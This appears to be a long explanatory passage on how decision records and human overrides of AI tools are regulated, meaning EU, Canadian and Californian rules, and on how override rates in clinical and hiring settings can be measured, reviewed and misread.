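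The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The retention duty covers only logs under the deployer's control. If the dosing tool's logs are stored on the developer's servers, the developer must keep them under a separate duty in Article 16, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces. A hospital should therefore settle in the contract how it will get access to them.

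Six months is short for a medical dispute. If the antibiotic patient complained after seven months, the order and the doctor's note would probably still be in the medical record, which hospitals usually keep for years, but the log of what the tool had read and displayed might be gone. An investigator could then read the doctor's reason for disagreeing with the tool, but not the tool's advice.

According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, people can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers nearly all the uses in Annex III, but not systems that are high-risk only because they are regulated products. A rejected job applicant could use it, but the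 antibiotic patient probably couldn't, because a dosing tool would normally come under the Act as a medical device.

BEUC, a European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. That would be difficult without a record, because an accurate account of the software's role must include whether the manager opened the application. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. According to a commentary from AlgoSoc, it is likely to have limited practical effect alongside the similar right in data-protection law.

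### When the EU rules apply

Most of these duties aren't yet in force. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before their original date of 2 August 2026. The adopted text, published by the Council of the EU (2026), gives as reasons the late arrival of technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. The new dates are in Article 113 of the Act as amended, which Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces from the EU's Official Journal:

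| System | Articles 12, 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market by the relevant date | Only after a significant change to their design |
| The same, if intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The exemption in the third row leaves a large gap. A private hospital that installs a dosing tool in July 2028 may never have to keep the tool's logs under the Act if nobody significantly changes the design. A learned model might lose this exemption when its developer retrains it, depending on whether retraining counts as a significant change.

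The Omnibus didn't change the wording of any of the four articles, but it lets the Commission limit some duties for regulated products if the law specific to those products gives equivalent or better protection. These include the duties in Articles 12 and 14, but not those in Article 26. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to say which products and duties are affected. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026) confirms that medical devices otherwise remain in the high-risk regime.

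It is unclear whether candidates can enforce the Article 86 right to an explanation yet. The Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading the right has applied since 2 August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk. A candidate who asked for an explanation today could expect the employer to reply that no system is legally high-risk yet.

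### Canada's directive and its scoring

Canada's federal government has had rules on automated decision-making for its own departments since 2019. Its *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the rules also cover tools that assist an officer who makes the final decision. An immigration tool like the Home Office's IPIC would therefore be covered in Canada, even though staff can reject its recommendations.

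An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required departments to document their systems' decisions and make the data those systems used and generated traceable. At higher impact levels, departments had to give a meaningful explanation to people who were refused a benefit or service, and a human had to make the final decision. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* describes the changes as increasing transparency, senior-level accountability and monitoring.

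Departments determine their impact level by completing a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Older versions included questions about whether the audit trail identified the authorised decision-maker and the version of the system behind each decision, whether people could override the system, and whether the department logged overrides. The same 2025 update added more detailed questions. The current guide, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, lists "audit trails, system-produced reasons for decisions, and the recourse process" under procedural fairness, where good answers earn mitigation points.

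Those points lower a department's risk score only if its mitigation answers earn at least 80% of the available points, which means 62 out of 77. The department then takes 15% off its risk score, which can be as high as 169 points before the reduction.

Suppose a department has 90 risk points, or 53% of the maximum, which puts it in Level III (high impact). If logging overrides raises its mitigation score from 61 to 62, its risk score falls to 76.5, or 45%, which is Level II (moderate impact). Under the earlier version of the directive, a human did not have to make the final decision at Level II, so a promise to record human overrides could help a department qualify to make decisions without one.

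The assessment gives points for a decision record but doesn't require one for a lower score, because a department can miss 15 mitigation points and still get the full reduction. The 37 questions on data quality, procedural fairness and privacy are worth an average of 1.8 points each, so a department could probably answer "no" to the questions about audit trails, decision-makers and overrides and make up the points elsewhere.

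Outside experts also review systems at Level II and above. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) tells departments to give reviewers the audit trails and information on the processes that support their use. This is sensible, since a trail is of little use without a process for reading it. But the review takes place before the system goes live, so reviewers can examine what the trail can record but not what officers later enter in it.

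### California's four-year rule

The United States has no general equivalent of the EU's AI Act, but some US rules require specific records. California's Civil Rights Council writes the state's employment discrimination rules. Since 1 October 2025, these rules have required employers to keep data from automated-decision systems, including inputs and outputs, for four years, along with other employment records. They cover software that helps a person make hiring and other employment decisions, as well as software that makes those decisions alone.

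This would mean that the hiring manager's employer keeps the applications, the colours and the rejections for eight times as long as the EU minimum. The longer period makes sense because a rejected candidate may not suspect discrimination until others have compared their experiences.

However, a duty to keep records does not require an employer to create them. If the manager never wrote down why they rejected a red candidate, the employer has no record of the reason to keep. The rule may even discourage managers from writing notes, because anything they write will be available to a claimant's lawyer for four years. An employer that wants candid reasons has to ask for them despite this disincentive.

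### Standards that would fill in the details

Article 12 is so general that technical standards will largely determine what developers log. Once the EU has published a European standard's reference in the Official Journal, a company that follows the standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities assume it meets the duties the standard covers (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now*, 2026). Companies may comply in other ways, but they must then show that they meet those duties.

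The two most relevant standards projects are ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging by AI systems, and prEN 18229-1, a European one on logging, transparency and human oversight. Both were still drafts in 2025. An international standard creates the presumption of conformity only after European standards bodies adopt it and the EU then cites it. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) names delays in European standards as one of the causes of the postponement. A hospital buying a tool now therefore can't assume that "compliant logging" has a settled meaning, and has to write the log fields it wants into the contract.

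Even when finished, the standards will barely cover the duty to give reasons. The Omnibus requires the Commission to request standards for the Chapter III rules, which set requirements for high-risk systems and obligations for the companies and organisations that handle them. The duty to give reasons is in Article 86, outside that chapter. A developer could therefore follow a logging standard and still leave an employer unable to explain a rejection.

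### The antibiotic record under each regime

None of these laws clearly covers the antibiotic case. The Canadian directive binds federal departments, the Californian rule covers employment, and Article 86 probably excludes medical devices. But the record's fields are still a useful test if we assume that each regime applies in full. In the table, "implied" means that an organisation would struggle to meet some other duty without the field, and "earns points" refers to the Canadian questionnaire. The Canadian column uses the pre-June 2025 versions of the directive and questionnaire, so the current rules may be stricter.

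| Field | EU AI Act | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Implied by traceability | Compulsory |
| Version of the tool | Implied by traceability | Earns points |
| Advice | Implied by monitoring | Compulsory |
| Stated uncertainty | Not required | Not required |
| Person and role | Compulsory only for remote biometric identification | Earns points |
| Whether the advice was displayed or opened | Not required | Not required |
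| Own judgement before the advice | Not required | Not required |
| Response, including an override | Implied by monitoring | Earns points |
| Action taken | Implied by the right to an explanation | Implied by the duty to explain |
| Difference between response and action | Not required | Not required |
| Reason | Implied by the right to an explanation | Implied by the duty to explain |
| Outcome | Implied by monitoring | Implied by monitoring |

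The table has no column for California because the state's rule would treat every field the same way. The hospital would have to keep for four years whatever it had recorded, but wouldn't have to record anything more.

For a tool like this one, the EU column contains no compulsory fields. The Act requires the developer to build a system that can log relevant events and the hospital to keep the logs, but it doesn't specify what an entry must contain. Some of the "implied" entries are also debatable. A hospital could claim to monitor the tool with monthly accuracy figures and never store an individual response, though an inspector might not accept this. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists as evidence of oversight a named reviewer, their authority to decide, what triggers an intervention, an escalation route, and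 a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. The Act itself doesn't list these items, which are professional advice about proof.

No regime requires some of the most informative fields, such as the doctor's own judgement before the advice and a check of her response against the later order. If the record doesn't show that the pop-up reached her screen, the hospital can't fairly blame her for ignoring it.

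### A fixed minimum or sector rules

Legislators have a reasonable case for leaving the details to each sector. An antibiotic record needs to include a laboratory result that arrives three hours later, while someone investigating a recruitment decision would want to know who else was on the shortlist. Hospitals already have rules about medical records, and a second set could leave staff entering the same facts twice. A general law could also keep a wrong requirement in force for a decade. If the EU had made a written reason compulsory for every override, it could have produced more meaningless entries like the "CCCC" typed by doctors in Riyadh.

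The first argument for a fixed minimum is that the hospital and the developer choose which fields to record, and either may be at fault. A hospital also can't easily add a field to software it has already bought, and a developer has little reason to build one that no law requires. Sector rules may arrive late or never, and some sectors have no regulator interested in writing them. Job applicants also have no equivalent of the medical record to fall back on.

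Much of this disagreement disappears if the minimum contains only what software can record automatically: the inputs, the version, the advice as displayed, the person logged in, their response and the final action, each with a time. Recording these takes professionals no time, and they mean much the same in a hospital, a job centre and a recruitment office. The US rule for food and drug companies already does something similar by specifying how companies must protect their audit trails across many kinds of work. Sectors could then decide when to ask for a reason, when to collect a first judgement and how to measure outcomes, since these take staff time and depend on the work.

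Privacy is a stronger objection to this minimum than cost. If every response had to carry a name, employers would have a complete record of how often each staff member disagreed with the software, and managers could use it as Penda used its left-in-red rates. The law would need to limit who may see the names and for what purpose. It could also tie the retention period to the time people have to complain. Deleting records after six months protects staff from old data, but it also removes the evidence that the antibiotic doctor would need if the patient sued her in the second year.

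## What override records can and cannot show

The override rate, the share of recommendations that users override, is the easiest figure to calculate from decision records. If doctors override 150 of a dosing tool's 1,000 recommendations, the rate is 15%. Overrides that correct a mistake and overrides that create one count equally towards the rate, so a manager can't conclude from a high rate that the tool is bad, or from a low one that the doctors have stopped checking.

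### Two teams with the same override rate

Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong. Two teams receive the same recommendations, and each overrides 150 of them:

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice overridden | 60 | 80 |
| Good advice overridden | 90 | 70 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 40 | 20 |
| Errors in the final decisions | 130 | 90 |

If both teams had accepted all the advice, each would have made 100 errors, so Team A's overrides added 30 errors and Team B's removed 10. Overriding wrong advice removes an error and overriding good advice adds one, so overrides reduce errors only if more than half of them correct wrong advice. That share was 40% for Team A and 53% for Team B.

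These teams are fairly similar, but in principle 150 overrides could leave as few as 50 errors or as many as 250. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a more extreme example, in which an AI is right two-thirds of the time, people follow it two-thirds of the time, and their decisions could be anywhere from 33.3% to 100% correct.

The more-than-half rule assumes that everyone who rejects wrong advice then makes the right decision. A doctor who rightly rejects 500 mg might choose 750 mg when the patient needs 1,000 mg. The rule also gives every error the same weight. If accepting wrong advice does three times as much harm as rejecting good advice, overrides do more good than harm when more than a quarter of them are corrections, and Team A's would have helped overall.

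The override rate also doesn't show how accurate the tool is. If the tool had made 200 mistakes instead of 100, both teams might still have overridden 150 recommendations. A low rate doesn't mean that users agree with the tool either, as shown by the Polish clerks who feared their supervisors.

The number of overrides depends on what a hospital counts as an override. An earlier study at the Seoul hospital, using only logs, found an override rate of 61.9%, while Park and colleagues found 92.9% after reading patients' records. Repeat prescriptions that the logs had missed explain part of the gap, but the choice of alerts and a new database of drug rules may also have contributed.

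In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, users overrode 742 of 1,243 blood pressure alerts, or 59.6%. In 650 of those overrides, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient, so most overrides were closer to putting off a decision than to rejecting the advice. *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates* counts the alerts that led to a meaningful clinical action, such as placing an order. That measure excludes clicks that led to no such action, but it doesn't distinguish a doctor who sensibly defers a decision from one who dismisses the alert unread.

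### How reviewers judge an override

Someone has to read the cases to find out whether the overrides were justified. Doctors, pharmacists and nurses in most studies of drug alerts first agree on criteria for a justified override, drawing on guidelines and their own experience. Reviewers then check each override against the patient's chart.

In the 23 studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, average override rates ranged from 46% to 96%, and reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. The appropriate share was 63% to 100% for allergy alerts, 27% to 88% for kidney alerts, and 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts.

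*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013), a study of 36 primary care practices in the Boston area, shows how much depends on the criteria. It examined rule-based interaction alerts from which the hospital group had already removed unimportant warnings. Prescribers still overrode 60% of them. The researchers randomly selected eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, 496 in all.

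They judged 158 of the 496 (31.9%) inappropriate, mostly because the two drugs together put the patient at risk of something serious, such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. The prescribers had given these reasons for the 496 overrides:

| Reason | Overrides |
|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | 218 |
| Will adjust dose as recommended | 84 |
| "Other", with no explanation | 80 |
| Patient has already tolerated the combination | 78 |
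| "Other", with an explanation | 18 |
| More than one reason | 16 |
| No reasonable alternatives | 2 |

The researchers then checked whether prescribers had done what they promised. Prescribers had promised to monitor the patient in 121 of the overrides that passed the first screening, but the charts showed the monitoring in only 43. Across all the reasons, the charts supported 214 of the 338 "appropriate" overrides. So 68% of the 496 overrides were appropriate if a good reason was enough, but only 43% if the prescriber also had to act on it. Because the sample came from the heaviest overriders, neither figure describes the practices as a whole.

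Another study in Poly's review covers the same three years and shares several authors with Slight's, yet it judged only 12% of overridden interaction alerts appropriate. The samples differed, but a gap that wide probably also reflects different criteria.

Reviewers also depend on the chart, so a doctor who had a good reason but didn't write it down looks careless. If the antibiotic doctor had typed "CCCC", a reviewer would have had to guess why she kept the full dose. Reviewers who know how the case ended also risk hindsight bias.

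Agreement between reviewers is only partly reassuring, because two reviewers who apply the same flawed criteria to the same incomplete chart can still agree closely. Researchers often measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. In the studies that reported it to Poly's standard, kappa ranged from 0.79 to 0.97. Park and colleagues, whose alerts didn't collect reasons, reached only 0.47 on whether an alert was relevant and 0.28 on whether the doctor had responded appropriately.

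Unlike most researchers, Park and colleagues also reviewed alerts that doctors appeared to have followed. Only 14 of the 200 alerts logged as overridden were clinically relevant, as were 14 of the 182 logged as followed, so whether a doctor had overridden an alert was almost no guide to its relevance. The reviewers judged 92.4% of the doctors' responses appropriate, but most of those responses consisted of disregarding a useless alert. Doctors responded inappropriately to 15 of the 28 relevant alerts.

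### An experiment in which most overrides were mistakes

In one experiment, people who overrode an AI were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether used-car prices were reasonable. Each person judged 16 listings with advice from a language model. The researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time, judged against the verdicts of three car experts.

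Participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials. They overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so fewer than a third of the overrides were corrections. About 64% of the final decisions were correct, compared with the 75% participants would have reached by accepting all the advice.

The users had some sense of when the AI was mistaken, since they rejected about 39% of its wrong advice and 28% of its correct advice. But there was three times as much correct advice, so they rejected more correct advice than wrong advice overall. At these rates, overrides would have improved the decisions only if the AI had been right less than about 58% of the time. As a tool becomes more accurate, its users have to get better at spotting its mistakes for their overrides to improve decisions.

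The experiment also shows how a falling override rate can mislead. Some participants saw only the AI's overall verdict. Others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, with an explanation for each. The fuller display cut the override rate from 35% to 26% and raised accuracy from 61.8% to 66.9%, but participants who saw it caught 35% of the AI's errors, compared with 44% for those who saw only the overall verdict. The difference in errors caught could be due to chance, but the extra information mostly led people to agree with the AI more often, with no sign that it helped them find mistakes.

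These findings may not fully apply to doctors. The participants were ordinary car buyers, because the researchers excluded dealers and appraisers. They saw the same photographs, specifications and price as the AI, and were not told whether they had been right. The doctor in the antibiotic example knew about two results that the tool hadn't read. Someone with information like that might reject 80% of wrong advice and only 10% of correct advice. Even if the AI were right 75% of the time, 73% of that person's overrides would be corrections.

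The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* concerns a nurse in Nevada who reportedly intervened when a sepsis alert prompted intravenous fluids for a dialysis patient, who may have been unable to get rid of the extra fluid. People tend to report the overrides that went well, so reports like this can't show how often experts are right.

The drug-alert studies suggest that a prescriber's expertise doesn't guarantee an appropriate override. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (2014), Cho, Slight and colleagues reviewed 289 overrides of rule-based kidney alerts and judged only 29.4% appropriate. Most of the appropriate ones involved a temporary dip in kidney function or a value close to the threshold. These resemble the antibiotic case, in which the doctor had reason to distrust a single number. In many of the others, the prescriber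 said the patient had tolerated the drug before, but the reviewers sometimes had trouble finding support for this in the chart.

Laboratory research can't yet settle whether doctors' overrides help. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI when they should, and 20 of them used novices. A hospital that wants to know about its own doctors will have to review some of their overrides.

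### How overrides could improve a tool

An override can tell a developer what to fix, provided that the developer knows what kind of disagreement it was. Singh and colleagues propose five types. The examples here apply them to the dosing tool:

| Type | Example | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| Context: the user knows something the tool doesn't | Two earlier results were normal | The data the tool reads |
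| Judgement: both have the same information | The doctor considers an undertreated infection the greater danger | The tool's ranking of the options |
| Workflow: the user agrees but can't act now | The doctor will change the dose after the ward round | Nothing; leave the case out of the training data |
| Protocol: a local rule takes priority | The infection team must approve every dose reduction | The tool's knowledge of local rules |
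| Capability: the user lacks the skill or confidence | A new doctor has never reduced this drug and waits for a specialist | The support the tool gives the user |

Users don't label their overrides by type, so software would have to infer the type from the alternative they chose, their past overrides, what colleagues did and any reason they gave. Singh and colleagues recommend giving each type a probability instead of assigning every override a single type. The antibiotic doctor's written reason would make the type fairly easy to infer. Without it, her decision to keep the full dose could fit any of the five types.

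Capability overrides are the most dangerous to misread. In Singh's example, 35 of 50 primary care clinicians won't start a recommended heart-failure drug because they doubt they can manage it, and instead refer the patient to a cardiologist. A system that learns from the majority would treat the recommendation as bad and stop making it, which removes correct advice where clinicians most need help following it. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias.

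Their remedy is to give more weight to clinicians who are more capable in the relevant area. Each clinician gets a capability score between 0 and 1, and the weight is a base amount plus a multiple of that score. Suppose the 35 who refuse score 0.2 and the 15 who accept score 0.9. With a base of 0.1 and a multiple of 1, a simplified vote comes out as follows:

- Refuse: 35 × 0.3 = 10.5
- Accept: 15 × 1.0 = 15

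The system keeps the correct recommendation. But if the base is 0.5, the totals are 24.5 and 21, and the system suppresses it. The method therefore works only if somebody chooses the weights well and the scores are right.

The system estimates a clinician's capability partly from how well its current model of good treatment predicts what that clinician does, and it updates that model mainly from clinicians it rates as capable. A doctor who is right when most colleagues are wrong could therefore score badly and lose influence. If the most experienced clinicians share a bad habit, the weighting strengthens it. Singh and colleagues acknowledge both risks and want to check the system against patients' outcomes, which the system wouldn't learn from.

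A suppressed recommendation is also hard to recover. Once the tool stops showing it, nobody can accept or override it, so the records gain no new evidence that the tool was wrong to drop it. The override rate falls, and the tool appears to be working well. Singh and colleagues suggest that developers periodically test low-ranked recommendations on stored cases, compare the tool with guidelines and track what it has stopped recommending. A hospital could ask for a list of dropped recommendations with every new version.

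There is little evidence for any of this yet. The framework grew out of work on a single platform, and Singh and colleagues say they will report its validation separately. In the meantime, the five types are useful for sorting cases by hand. A developer shouldn't let a system retrain itself on overrides until someone has shown that the system can tell the types apart.

### The outcome nobody sees

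A record can include the outcome of the chosen action, but not what would have happened under the rejected one. If the doctor keeps the full antibiotic dose and the patient recovers, nobody can tell whether the patient would also have recovered on half the dose. Similarly, nobody will observe how a rejected job candidate would have performed in the job.

Some cases show whether the tool was right, whatever the user did. The result of the repeat creatinine test did not depend on which dose the patient was on. But the test showed only whether the tool had used a correct number, not which dose was better for the patient.

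An obvious substitute is to compare patients whose doctors overrode the tool with patients whose doctors followed it. This can give the wrong answer if doctors override more often for sicker patients, as in these invented figures:

| Patients harmed | Advice overridden | Advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| Very ill | 20 of 80 (25%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Less ill | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All | 21 of 100 (21%) | 14 of 100 (14%) |

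The patients whose doctors overrode the tool did worse overall, but only because most of them were very ill to begin with. Within each group of similarly ill patients, they did better than the others. An analyst can correct for this if the record includes how ill each patient was, but not if the doctor judged it from the patient's face and never wrote it down.

The best-known figures on harm compare inappropriate overrides with appropriate ones, so they can't show how many patients would have been safe if the doctor had followed the alert. One intensive-care study in Poly's review found 16.5 actual or potential adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, against 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. This difference suggests that the reviewers who classified the overrides could identify risky decisions, unless knowing about the harm influenced their judgments.

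A randomised trial can show more than override records can. Penda's clinics showed the AI's advice to some clinicians and only logged it for others, so researchers could compare patients' outcomes with and without the advice. This tests the tool and its users together. Testing the overrides separately would mean making some clinicians follow advice they had rejected, which is acceptable only where either option is reasonable.

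### Using the records to judge staff

Managers will also want to compare individual prescribers, but there are usually too few alerts per person to do this reliably. In Cho's study, 544 of the 584 prescribers had received 20 or fewer kidney alerts in three years. A prescriber who overrides 78% of alerts in the long run could easily override 12 of 20 in one period and 19 of 20 in another by chance.

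With enough alerts, a prescriber's override rate becomes more stable, but it still doesn't show who has better judgement. Cho and colleagues compared heavy overriders, who overrode 95.0% of their alerts, with lighter ones, who overrode 78.9%. Reviewers judged 28.4% of the first group's overrides appropriate and 31.6% of the second group's. That difference gives a manager little basis for assuming the heavy overriders are careless. Talking to them could still be worthwhile, since 40 prescribers received almost half of all the alerts.

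Clinicians also have different patients. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* notes that the override rate of one alert depended on how many patients came in and how ill they were. The record may also name the wrong person. Cho and colleagues left physician assistants out of one comparison because they couldn't tell whether the assistant or the supervising doctor had responded to the alert.

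A target does more damage than a bad comparison because it changes what people do. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth, used an algorithm called nH Predict to estimate how long patients would need nursing home care. According to a news report archived by the AI Incident Database, the company told case managers in 2022 to keep stays within 3% of the algorithm's projection, then narrowed this to 1% in 2023. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. *Denied by AI*, the Online Journalism Awards' account of an investigation by the health news outlet STAT, describes the limit as an overall target and says employees who didn't keep to the projections faced dismissal.

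Patients' families have sued. Their *Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company disciplined and dismissed staff who deviated from the projections. UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that it doesn't use the tool to decide coverage and that the lawsuit has no merit. The two sides were still litigating in August 2026 (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026).

If the account of the target is right, staff had to make stays match the algorithm's predictions, so the company's records would make the algorithm look remarkably accurate. The lawsuit claims that more than 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed. That figure isn't the algorithm's error rate, because few patients appeal and those who do may have the strongest cases. But the reversals show a kind of disagreement that employees' records can no longer show once disagreeing puts their jobs at risk.

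A target for more overrides would be no better. Staff who had to reject 10% of recommendations to prove they were paying attention would reject 10%, whether or not that many were wrong.

Fear of punishment can have the same effect as a target. *Nurses vs. AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse in California who was sure a sepsis alert was wrong because it hadn't accounted for her patient's leukaemia. She needed a doctor's approval to override it, and the article raises the question of whether hospitals should discipline nurses who override wrongly. If a nurse in that position follows the alert to stay out of trouble, the developer sees an acceptance and never learns that leukaemia can set off false alarms. Such doubts deserve a hearing, since Scientific American reports that later evaluations found a widely used sepsis predictor from Epic substantially less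 accurate than its marketing suggested. Epic says the model improved outcomes and a newer version performs better.

A hospital could respond by separating learning from discipline. The people who review overrides to improve the tool would see cases without names and wouldn't report to the staff's managers. Managers would open a named record only after a complaint or a serious incident, under a different procedure. Staff would then feel less pressure to hide doubts or word their explanations to protect themselves legally, and the developer would get more honest explanations.

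Separating override review from discipline has drawbacks. A reviewer might find that a doctor dismisses every allergy warning without reading it, and someone would need to step in to protect patients. The hospital has to say in advance which conduct reviewers must report, and keep that list short. It also can't promise that a court won't ask for the records. There seems to be no study of whether separation makes people more honest about why they override warnings, so a hospital that tries it should compare the reasons they give before and after.

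### What to sample and review

Reviewing only overrides would miss the 40 wrong recommendations that Team A accepted, so a hospital should randomly sample both overrides and acceptances. Suppose it reviews 50 of Team A's 150 overrides and finds that 30 rejected good advice, then reviews 170 of the 850 acceptances and finds that eight followed wrong advice. Scaling up gives an estimated 30 × 3 = 90 errors from overrides and 8 × 5 = 40 from acceptances, or 130 in total. At five minutes a case, the review takes about 18 hours.

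The sample of acceptances has to be larger because mistakes are rarer among them. In 50 acceptances, the hospital would expect to find about two errors for Team A and one for Team B, a difference too small to tell the teams apart.

Reviewers should first see the case without the user's response and write down what they would have done. Otherwise they may judge acceptances too leniently, because the user and the tool agree.

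Random samples will contain few cases of serious harm, so the hospital also needs to review every such case and keep those cases out of the error estimate. It should also review some cases in which the tool gave no advice, because override records don't include warnings the tool failed to give.

An acceptance still won't show whether the user relied on the advice, since, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, nobody can infer reliance when the user's first answer already matched it. With first judgements from a small random sample, though, the hospital can calculate two much better figures than the override rate:

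- When the user was wrong at first and the tool was right, how often did the user switch?
- When the user was right at first and the tool was wrong, how often did the user hold firm?

A team that always accepts the tool's advice accepts 100% of the correct advice and overrides 0% of the wrong advice. A team that never accepts it scores the reverse. Together, these two figures can distinguish good judgement from either habit, which a single override rate can't do.

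The ICO's *Human review* guidance recommends logging overrides with their reasons and testing the review process on a sample of decisions. It also suggests "mystery shopping", in which an organisation deliberately gives reviewers misleading information to check that their input is meaningful. A hospital could do this safely with invented patients. For example, it could give the dosing tool a creatinine result from the wrong patient. If ten doctors in a row then halved the dose as the tool recommended, this would suggest that they weren't checking the result, a problem that a year of override rates might never reveal.
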